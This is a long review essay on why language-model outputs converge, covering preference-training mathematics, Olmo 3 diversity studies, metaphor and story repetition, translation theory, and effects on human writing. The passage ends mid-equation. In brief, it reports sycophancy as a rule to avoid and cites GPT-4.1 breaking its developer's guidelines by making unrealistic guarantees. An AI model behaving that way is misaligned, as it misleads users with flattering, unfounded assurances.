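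Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4, all models from 2025. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that OpenAI, using its own test, had found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Anthropic has continued to test for even-handedness in 2026, including in Claude Sonnet 5.

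Small differences between the leading scores mean little. Axios quotes Anthropic acknowledging that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. The choice of grader also affects the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders and reports that Claude appeared to put more weight on whether the two answers were equal in substance and presentation.

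A model could get a perfect score for even-handedness while fully committing to a position in each answer. For example, it could write a passionate case for the Affordable Care Act when asked for one, and an equally passionate case against it when asked for that. The measure of opposing views comes closer to capturing the neutrality that people complain about, because answers score higher when they use words such as "although" to bring in the other side. A user who asked for a one-sided speech might find those additions annoying.

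The test also can't detect an option that both answers leave out. Two answers about healthcare can be equally good even if both discuss insurance premiums and neither mentions how many doctors a country trains. Tests of even-handedness therefore need to be combined with a measure like Peter and colleagues' count of topics.

### When neutrality is right

Developers defend political reticence as a deliberate choice. Fortune reports that Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude include avoiding unsolicited political opinions and describing opposing views well enough that their supporters would recognize them. This is reasonable for questions that depend on values, such as how to weigh a fetus's interests against a pregnant woman's. A newspaper columnist who takes a side is one of many, but a popular model that took the same side in every conversation would influence a very large number of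 people. Users also disagree with one another, and someone who wants to understand a dispute may learn more from the strongest case for each side than from a verdict.

The same argument applies to the range of topics. Peter and colleagues accept that diversity isn't a goal in itself, because restoring everything that training removed would also restore toxic and harmful views. They want to preserve valuable topics, but acknowledge that people will disagree about which those are.

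The defence is much weaker when a person has asked for help expressing an opinion. If a student who opposes self-driving cars asks for a grammar check, the model has no reason to soften or reverse that position. Neutrality is also a mistake where the evidence is one-sided. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equal space would mislead them.

Neutrality about values is different from uncertainty about facts, which a model may express in words that don't match how likely it is to be right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026) cites evidence that models often express certainty and doubt, but that these expressions don't reliably track their underlying confidence. It also cites research showing that the confidence people perceive in these expressions can differ from the confidence expressed.

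Suppose a model answers 200 factual questions, saying "probably" in 100 answers and "certainly" in the other 100. If 70 of the "probably" answers and 72 of the "certainly" answers are correct, the reader learns almost nothing from which word the model used. Using "probably" more or less often would change how confident the model sounds, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The model would need to say "certainly" only where it is nearly always right.

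Kranich and Bicsár distinguish between epistemic markers that express uncertainty and those that soften a claim out of politeness. A company that writes that growth "is likely to plateau" doesn't know the future. When it writes "Perhaps that's why we have one of the lowest staff turnovers in our industry", it is mainly trying not to boast. Kranich and Bicsár could not reliably separate the two uses in individual sentences, because many hedges serve both purposes. With a model, researchers can at least check the factual claims. If it hedges as much on questions it always answers correctly as on those it often gets wrong, its hedges are a form of politeness and don't indicate how likely an answer is to be right.

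## Where in training the narrowing arises

A model's answers become less varied when something moves probability from rare answers to common ones. For example, a base model might complete "Time is a ..." with one image 40% of the time, a second image 10% of the time, and each of fifty others 1% of the time. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.16, 0.01 and 0.0001, and dividing each by the total for all 52 images, 0.175, makes them add up to 1 again. The most common image's share rises from 40% to 91%, while the second's falls from 10% to 6% and the combined share of the fifty others falls from 50% to 3%.

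The ranking hasn't changed, and every image is still possible. But the favourite used to be 40 times as likely as any one of the rare images, and it is now 1,600 times as likely. Any exponent above 1 has this kind of effect:

| Exponent | Favourite | Second | Fifty others together | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 40% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 9% | 15% | 58% |
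| 2 | 91% | 6% | 3% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 97% |

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using the chance that two answers match. One divided by that chance is the number of equally likely answers that would match as often. In the example, squaring reduces this number from 5.7 to 1.2.

Anyone who runs a model can sharpen it in this way by lowering the temperature, a setting that raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability. But raising the temperature does little to stop assistants from repeating themselves. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked an assistant model 790 questions, ten times each. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers were close enough in wording to form a single group. At a temperature of 1.5, the figure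 was still 38%. Most of the sharpening must therefore be in the probabilities the model learned rather than in the sampling settings.

### How raters' tastes could sharpen a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that the sharpening comes from typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. They cite psychological research that found people like what they have seen before and tend to believe what is easy to read.

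Their derivation starts from the usual form of preference training. Developers turn the raters' choices into a reward *r*(*y*) for each answer *y*, then train the model to earn a high average reward. They also penalize it for moving far from the starting model, since it might otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of an answer before this training and *q*(*y*) is the probability afterwards, the training maximizes

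Σ *q*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *q*(*y*) ln[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)],

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. That requires *r*(*y*) − *β* ln[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)] to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

Zhang and colleagues then split the reward into two parts, *r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* ln *p*(*y*). Here *u* is how useful the answer really is, and *α* is how strongly raters favour text that the base model finds probable. Substituting this into the previous line gives

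*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) · e^(*u*(*y*)/*β*).

If all the answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out, leaving the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*. The squaring in the example corresponds to *α* = *β*, and a weaker penalty sharpens the distribution more. Equal usefulness is a reasonable assumption for metaphors or jokes, where many answers are about equally good, but not for arithmetic.

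To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a 2023 collection of ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and its odds of being preferred rose by 42% to 47% with each standard deviation of difference in typicality. In four other collections, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those collections used GPT-4's ratings, so the bias may not be limited to human raters.

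However, matching the pairs for correctness doesn't match them for clarity. If typical text is also easier to follow, some of the apparent bias is sensible judgement. The ratings support the direction of the effect but leave its size uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.57 and 0.65, but they fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, and *β* would also have to be 0.0057 to square the distribution.

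Preference training can also narrow a model even when raters don't favor familiar text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximizing average reward, and that the penalty only pushes against it. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell two jokes, which raters score at 7.1 and 7.0. Under the formula above, training with *β* at 0.1 makes the higher-scoring joke 2.7 times as likely as the other. With *β* at 0.01, it becomes 22,000 times as likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* similarly finds that, under common settings such as a weak penalty, the distribution that training aims for is itself concentrated, so training more carefully towards it wouldn't restore the variety.

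If typicality bias causes the narrowing, a model should repeat outputs that were already likely under its base version, whereas if reward maximization causes it, the model should repeat whatever scored highest, even if that was an unusual joke.

Neither can explain narrowing that happens before preference training, and Zhang and colleagues measured a lot of it. They had Tülu 3 70B, an open model from 2024, continue poems at each stage of its training. Its diversity score was 45.4% as a base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model learned from raters' choices. Developers may pick fine-tuning examples for the same familiar qualities that raters like, but the derivation doesn't cover that.

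### One base model, three kinds of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a more detailed comparison using the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model family from late 2025, and its developers release the model at every stage of training. Three lines of training start from the same base model. The Think line fine-tuned the model to reason step by step on 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct line trained the fine-tuned Think model on 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through preference training and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for its answers, many of which a program can check. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

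Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
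| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same training methods in the same order and ended up almost equally narrow, but they lost their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the example answers used in training. Two related models write alike, so a model that learns to imitate both learns a narrow range. In the Instruct line, training the narrowed Think model on broader examples restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which supports this explanation.

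To test whether the reasoning itself had narrowed the Think models' answers, the researchers also ran them with reasoning switched off. They report that this restored no diversity, which is fair for most tasks, but their detailed results show that diversity clearly rose in summarization. For one set of news articles, the final Think model's diversity score rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may come largely from bad summaries.

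Other models lose their variety at other stages. Liu measured the share of questions for which all ten of a model's answers fell into one group. In a line of models built on Mistral 7B, this share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training. In an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, it was only 0.5% at the end of training. This is compatible with the large loss of variety in Tülu's poems, because a model's answers can become much less varied without all ten falling into one group.

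In Olmo 3, wording often became more varied as meaning narrowed. On story writing, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern across assistant models. The base model may have scored low on wording partly because base models tend to get stuck repeating themselves. On some mathematics and coding tasks, wording became less varied too.

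The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety, but also many of its weaknesses. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model rated the Think and Instruct stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, but rated the RL-Zero stories no better than the base model's.

### How much of the loss is the loss of mistakes

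Some variety comes from mistakes and isn't worth keeping. On the school mathematics problems, the base model got about 8 or 9 of its 16 answers right, and the final Think model got about 15. Answers can be wrong in many ways, so when a model stops making mistakes, its answers will look less diverse even if it can still use several good methods.

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss among all the answers and again among the correct ones. If the loss is just as large among correct answers, removing mistakes can't explain it. The results varied widely:

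| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming from a function description (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Removing mistakes explains most of the narrowing in programming, less than half in mathematics, and little in following format instructions.

No such calculation is possible for stories or questions about values. Diversity fell by 63% in stories and, for the Think model, by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. Some of the variety lost in stories was probably poor writing, since the judge strongly preferred the later stories. Human answers to the same prompts would therefore be a better target for an assistant than a base model's full variety, but this study didn't include any.

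### What base models already favour

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the convergence is already latent in the base model and that later training reveals and strengthens it. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on 950 general example answers and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics, which included time and nostalgia. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic.

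After the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights, it compared time to a river in 57% of its answers, although no training example had done so. They then trained it again with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, the model compared time to a river in 90% of its answers. When the extra metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model never mentioned sandwiches. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

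Their other results support a weaker conclusion. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to make the model use it, and these would still have been less than 1% of the examples. Even a single odd example reduced the model's use of its favourite image. After the sandwich example, river metaphors fell from 57% to 39%, and after an example that compared nostalgia to a cupcake, the favourite image for nostalgia, a photograph, fell from 79% to 32%. The average drop was smaller in the main experiments, which updated only a small set of added weights. Still, unusual examples may help make an assistant more varied by reducing its use of a favourite image, even when it doesn't copy them.

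The more persuasive evidence comes from base models, which have had no further training. They produced fairly varied images when given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time". When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of that opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its responses, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. A few words typical of an assistant were enough to produce the narrowness seen in assistants. However, web text collected since late 2022 includes chatbots' answers, so these base models may have learned some of their assistant-like habits from earlier assistants.

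The favourites also depended on the examples in the prompt. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors, 99% of Llama's images for time were a river or a thief, compared with 29% when it gave three sensible but less common ones.

### How far the two accounts fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears if a base model's variety comes from the many kinds of writing it can imitate. Suppose half the web pages with a metaphor for time are school exercises, where 80% of writers choose a river, and the other half are poems, where 5% do. A base model that imitates both equally will choose a river 42.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on answers that read like school exercises could raise this to 80% without teaching the model anything about time. Karouzos and colleagues would then be right to record a large loss of diversity at fine-tuning, and Fortier and colleagues would be right that the preference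 for rivers was already there.

Preference training could then sharpen the remaining distribution. If the other 20% of the answers were spread evenly over twenty images, squaring the probabilities would raise the river's share from 80% to 99.7%. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) makes a similar argument about a much smaller tendency, the use of em dashes, which it says training data creates and later training strengthens or weakens.

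The measurements fit this account reasonably well. Fortier and colleagues gave the hivemind prompts to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models at each stage after the base model, and found that answers were already very similar after fine-tuning. They describe the later changes as modest, but in the two Tülu models average similarity rose from 0.71 to 0.81 and from 0.73 to 0.82, so the later stages removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers.

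There is also evidence that the missing variety is still in the model. *Verbalized Sampling* tests prompts that ask for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. With this method, Tülu 3 kept 67% of its base model's diversity in poems after preference training, compared with 24% when asked directly. Part of the gain comes from asking for a list. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of models' jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related gap, in which assistant models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't undo the collapse, but they tested only switching off the reasoning.

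The two accounts still differ on whether training examples can determine which answer dominates. The base version of Olmo 3 favoured describing time as a thief in the assistant-style test, while the sample answers from its assistant versions describe time as a river. Later training, or at least the change of prompt, therefore replaced one dominant answer with another.

Stories are harder to reconcile with the idea that convergence is latent. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four assistant models available in April 2026, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using requests as simple as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, such as "Elias" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" appeared in just over half. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in recent English novels.

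Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of one of the four models, Olmo 3. The eleven words were rare in the web text. Of nearly 79,000 stories used in later training, only 3,053 contained any of them. The share was 3% in the stories used for fine-tuning, 8% in preference training and 11% in reinforcement learning. The model therefore wrote about lighthouse keepers far more often than they appeared in any part of its training data.

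That is difficult to explain by typicality bias or by the river-like favourites of base models, and it suggests that a few later examples can have a very large effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a word's frequency on the web may differ from its probability after a request for a story. A base model prompted like an assistant might already prefer lighthouses. Running Fortier's "Happy to help" test on the base version of Olmo 3 with a request for a story would be a quick way to check.

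Fortier and colleagues also suggest that convergence may arise naturally from the way language models learn, but Skobelev and colleagues provide good evidence that it doesn't have to. They fine-tuned four small assistant models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models initially gave more varied answers than people and others gave less varied ones, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

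They also prove that a model's chance of a match can differ from the target's by at most √*K*, where *K* measures the model's avoidable error in predicting the target. If *K* is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. A model that has learned its training answers well must therefore be about as varied as their source, whether that source is a varied group of people or two narrower models. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' explanation. But survey answers are much shorter than stories, and the proof doesn't apply to preference training, which has a different goal.

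### The causes proposed for translators

In translation, the editor is the closest counterpart to a rater. Oeser's editor asked for a more normal phrase than "triangle glance", and typicality bias similarly pushes a model toward more normal phrasing. But a rater's choices are averaged with thousands of others and affect the model's answers to everyone, while an editor's changes affect one book. A translator can also argue for the stranger phrase, as Oeser did.

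Pym's idea of risk avoidance partly applies to models. Translators and models are both under pressure to avoid complaints, but only translators have a reputation at stake. Many of the stories in Olmo's later training contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid both. That would be closer to risk avoidance than typicality bias is. An invented lighthouse keeper is safe in this sense, even though hardly any novelist would choose him. If Hamilton and Mimno are right, the safe choice for a model is one that won't embarrass its developer, which is not always the usual choice in the language.

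The base model's preference for river images is comparable to Halverson's gravitational pull, but the later sharpening that makes other images rarer is not.

Two of the causes proposed for translators don't apply when a model writes freely, because it has no source text to be faithful to and no author's idea to preserve. That may be why the two kinds of narrowing look different. A translator can only make the wording of someone else's ideas more ordinary, while a model has to supply the ideas too, and in Olmo 3 it was the ideas that converged. The strain of working in two languages is also an unlikely cause, since English-language assistants narrow when they answer English prompts. Translated training data doesn't explain why a model's English stories keep featuring a lighthouse, though it may explain why its German sounds foreign.

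### A controlled test

The studies of Olmo 3 compare models that differ in several ways at once. A cleaner experiment would start from one base model and change only the source of the example answers and the kind of preference training.

To vary the examples, researchers would fine-tune one copy of the base model on answers by thousands of different people and another on answers to the same prompts by a single assistant model, matched for length and quality. They would then make three versions of each copy. The first would have no preference training, and the second would learn from ordinary ratings. The third would learn from the same ratings, but the researchers would first estimate *α* and subtract *α* ln *p*(*y*) from the reward, which in the derivation brings the exponent back to 1.

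All six models and a large group of people would answer the hivemind prompts. If convergence is latent in the base model, all six models should be narrower than the people and should share the base model's favourites. If narrow examples cause the narrowing, only the models trained on the assistant's answers should start out narrow. If typicality bias is the cause, ordinary ratings should narrow a model more than corrected ones do. If maximizing reward is enough by itself to cause narrowing, the corrected ratings should narrow a model as well.

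To test the analogy with translators, researchers would have to change what raters reward. One group of raters could mark down anything odd, and another could give credit for apt but unexpected wording. Researchers would train a model on each set of ratings, then have both models translate Kenny's German passages, which contain invented words. They would also pay two groups of professional translators to translate the same passages, one under each set of rules. If the stricter rules led both the translators and the model to replace more of the invented words with ordinary English, pressure from evaluators would be a shared cause. If only the translators changed, their caution would probably depend on something a model lacks, such as a career.

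## What it means for model character and for variety in writing

Some of the narrowing in training is deliberate. A base model will imitate a liar as readily as an honest person, so a developer who wants an honest assistant has to remove some of the base model's variety. The same training may also make the assistant's stories and metaphors repetitive, which developers don't intend.

### What developers ask for

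OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the style rules are defaults, which apply unless a user, or a company building on the model, asks for something else. They include directness, and warmth and professionalism suited to the context. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the 2025 version, described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists other rules from that version, including taking an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

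OpenAI lets some defaults shift more easily than others. A model can adjust its tone without being asked, so someone who types in slang might get a more casual reply. But it should stay objective unless the user explicitly asks otherwise, for instance by requesting a one-sided speech. OpenAI wants users to be able to see when a model's factual stance has changed.

OpenAI also wants similar requests to get similar treatment, and argues that detailed guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts". This makes sense for judgements, since two people who describe the same chest pain should both hear that they need a doctor, but less sense for fiction, where nobody loses out if two people who ask for a story get different ones. Nothing in these rules requires models' stories to be alike, so their sameness is probably a side effect of training.

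Published rules describe a goal that models often miss. OpenAI says its Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its current models do, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports gaps in compliance of up to 20% in tests of 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such guidelines. The developers' own models served as judges. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees.

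A uniform voice could help with even-handedness, because a model that describes every party in the same register won't sound friendlier to one of them, but it makes the other aims harder. Nieth and colleagues found that conversation was especially hard for the assistants they tested to match, so models may be far from achieving a tone that suits the context, although none of the tested models came from OpenAI. A dense default style also makes answers less direct. "Deposit retention lacks legal justification" gives the same answer as "Your landlord can't keep the deposit", but the reader has to work out who can't do what.

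### Character and mannerism

A person's character shows partly in what stays the same when the situation changes. A good doctor talks differently to a child and to a colleague but is honest with both. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can likewise change its tone while staying truthful. The assistants that Reinhart and colleagues studied in 2024 kept their noun-heavy style even when continuing informal speech. This consistency is a mannerism, and readers can learn little from it about how the model will judge anything.

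Mannerisms can make a model easy to recognize without giving it a character. GPT-4o's heavy use of "tapestry" and the many lighthouse keepers called Elias are distinctive, but they don't express a value or an opinion. A voice made up of such habits is closer to a lack of character, even if people rarely write that way.

Still, training a model to play one character should narrow its writing somewhat, because one person's writing varies less than that of millions. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, the words "Sure! Happy to help." were enough to make base models repeat a favourite metaphor, which suggests that character and repetition are closely connected. But one character can tell many stories, as a parent does when making up a different one each night. The parent avoids repeats partly by remembering last night's story. A model that starts each conversation without a record of the others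 can't avoid repeats on purpose, so its variety has to come from chance.

### The invisible translator

Lawrence Venuti, one of the two people who translated half the books in Laviosa's corpus, argued in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995) that fluent translation hides the translator. Publishers and readers of English expect a translation to read as if the author had written it in English, so translators use current standard English, whatever the style of the original. Readers then forget that a translator made choices, and don't notice how far the text has moved towards their own culture's values.

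Venuti accepted readable translations but objected to how narrow a range of English counts as readable. To widen that range, he suggested that translators choose books that don't fit what English readers expect of a foreign literature, or mix slang, dialect and archaic words into the standard language.

A fluent, neutral answer from a model can also hide choices, whereas an opinionated newspaper columnist at least reminds readers that somebody picked the examples. If someone asks for the most promising response to climate change, an assistant may calmly recommend renewable energy. The reader can't tell from the answer that assistants mention renewable energy far more often than base models do, as Peter and colleagues found, or that they seldom mention political and social approaches.

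The analogy with translation is weakest when a model writes freely, because there is no foreign author whose voice it could remove. It fits better when a model edits someone's essay into fluent prose that loses the writer's style or argument. Chatbot users also know that a machine wrote the answer, whereas readers of a fluent translation may forget the translator. Readers lose sight of the model only when someone presents its text as their own.

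Venuti's remedy doesn't transfer well to models either. A translator who uses a strange phrase shows readers that a particular person stands between them and the author. Many people shape a model's answer, including developers, raters and the writers of the training text, and an odd style would reveal none of them. Archaic words in a model's advice would make it look eccentric without making its omissions easier to see. Readers would learn more from published rules and a count of the missing topics.

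### Neutral and distinctive voices

A neutral voice is the safer default for text that goes out under the user's name. A letter of complaint should sound like the person complaining, who would have to edit out a model's more striking phrases. Predictable wording also helps people who use a model for many tasks, because they learn what it usually means and can notice when an answer is unusual. A joke that is charming once will become tiresome if a model repeats it in millions of conversations.

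The case for a distinctive voice is stronger in conversation. A reader who knows a film critic's tastes can correct for them, and a user can argue with a model that gives reasons for its views. If developers gave their models different characters, someone who consulted several would get more varied answers. But a distinctive answer can be as repetitive as a bland one, as Claude Fable 5's constant choice of gouda showed.

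A sensible compromise would keep the wording plain by default and let the model's character show in its judgement, such as which objection it raises or when it says that a plan won't work. The model could then speak plainly and still take positions. Changing its voice would not fix the repeated lighthouses, because they are a matter of content.

### People who write with models

Early experiments suggested that people who write with the same model produce more similar work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Padmakumar and He, first released in 2023, in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Using InstructGPT made different authors' essays more alike and reduced the variety of their words and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch,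 Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

A model can also shift people's opinions. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which 1,506 people were given a writing assistant that leaned towards one side of a debate. The assistant changed what people wrote and what they later said they believed.

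Inoshita and colleagues used a newer model and many more essays. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College. They prompted it separately to improve each essay, to strengthen the argument with counterarguments, and to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every essay on several qualities, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers measured narrowing by comparing the variance of the scores before and after revision. When the prompt asked only for an improvement, the standard deviation for cohesion (how clearly the parts of an essay connect) fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The variance therefore fell by 78% (1 − 0.22²/0.47²).

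| Change in variance between essays | "Improve" | "Strengthen the argument" | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints in an essay | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Most of the narrowing in cohesion came from weak essays improving, which few teachers would object to. Under the simplest prompt, the least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The change in originality is more worrying, because scores for the 34 essays with the most original structures fell from 2.86 to 2.05. Some of that fall is expected in a group chosen for its high scores, since a few of those essays probably scored high by luck.

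GPT-5 scored each essay on how many viewpoints it contained and how well it combined them. The variance of these scores rose, but that doesn't mean that students as a group expressed a wider range of views. The variance might have risen even if GPT-5-mini had added the same objection about bus fares to hundreds of essays. The original essays also averaged only 1.62, close to the bottom of the scale, which left their scores little room to differ.

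Students took no part in the revisions, so they couldn't reject changes they disliked. The study therefore shows what would happen if people accepted everything the model wrote. The closest real case is the heavy users in the trial that linked reliance on a model to more neutral essays. A grading model from the same family as the writing model may also overrate familiar prose. The difference between prompts is harder to dismiss, because the same grader scored all three versions. Asking for a stronger argument made the essays vary more in depth, while asking vaguely for improvement made them vary less.

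### Forty-four years of conference papers

Authors of published papers can reject a model's suggestions, so their papers may show less change. Kosch and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. The 2024 papers, submitted in September 2023, were the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT, so the researchers compared 2024–26 with the three years before.

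| CHI papers | 2021–23 | 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety (MTLD) | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| Share of content words | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| Flesch reading ease (lower is harder) | 29.4 | 22.3 |
| Hedges per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Boosters per 10,000 words | 42.5 | 49.4 |
| Self-mentions per 10,000 words | 176.6 | 152.8 |

The CHI papers became denser and less personal, like model prose. Hedging barely changed and boosters became more common, whereas GPT-4 used fewer of both than students did in the essays Jiang and Hyland compared. Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI prose did not become more uniform, partly because its vocabulary became more varied.

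The vocabulary result only weakly supports that conclusion, because MTLD measures each paper separately and can't detect when many papers adopt the same new words. Dense prose may also raise the score automatically. Kosch and colleagues found signs that authors increasingly write phrases like "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface", which drops "of" and "the", two of the most repeated words. In a 500-word passage, the rise in content words means about 15 fewer grammatical words, and many of the words that replace them will be new to the passage.

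Shared phrasing is a more direct test. The researchers took 25 papers from each year and measured the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small, began before ChatGPT and may already be over. Authors do not seem to be converging on stock phrases, but the measure can't detect shared arguments or structures.

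The denser prose may also have causes other than models. Words started getting longer in 2021 or 2022, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021. In the following years, the conference nearly tripled in size, gained many new authors and published far more papers about AI. Kosch and colleagues think language models sped up an older trend. That seems plausible, but showing it would require a study that followed the same authors over time.

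Writers and developers may also react against words that readers associate with machines. The rate of "delve" in CHI papers rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Authors may have learned to avoid it, or newer models may use it less. Over the same years, "underscore", which attracts less mockery, rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23.

### What people pick up from machine text

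Reading machine text could change how people write and speak even when they aren't using a model. Psycholinguists test this with syntactic priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. English speakers can say "She gave the boy a book" or "She gave a book to the boy", and people who have just read one version become more likely to use it.

In *MT syntactic priming effects on L2 English speakers* (2020), people who spoke English as a second language described pictures before and after a translation task with Google Translate. Afterwards they more often used the construction they had seen in its output, and the strength of this priming effect depended on how good their English was. Anastassia Shaitarova (2025), in *Generated Text as a Locus of Language Contact*, found strong priming among learners of German, both when they translated and when they produced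 their own sentences. She argues that machine text now influences languages as contact with a foreign language does.

Learners have more reason for concern because they have seen less ordinary usage. If a chatbot uses *auch* too rarely, someone who practises German with it every day might learn to do the same. Nobody has tested that example, and priming alone wouldn't prove it, since people prime one another too. A better test would have one group of learners read machine-written German and another read German by native speakers, then compare their writing several weeks later.

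Some evidence comes from speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts and found a moderate rise after 2022 in words that language models favour. The conversations were unscripted, so the words had entered the speakers' own speech. However, people on such podcasts read a lot about AI, and some of the words may already have been spreading. Kosch and colleagues cite another podcast study, by Yakura and colleagues, that estimated how speech would have developed without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to its release.

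### A feedback loop in numbers

If people copy how models write and developers train new models on what people write, human and model writing could drift together. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this process mathematically. They represent a style as a set of proportions, such as how often a writer introduces a contrast with "however" and how often with "but".

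At each step, a writer moves part of the way from their current style *p* towards a target. The target mixes the style they would prefer, *r*, with the model's style, *q*:

*p*(new) = (1 − *α*)*p* + *α*[(1 − *λ*)*r* + *λq*].

Here *α* is how fast the writer adapts, and *λ* is conformity, the weight the writer gives to the model's style. If the developer retrains the model on the writers' text, the model's style changes too:

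*q*(new) = *βq* + (1 − *β*)*P*,

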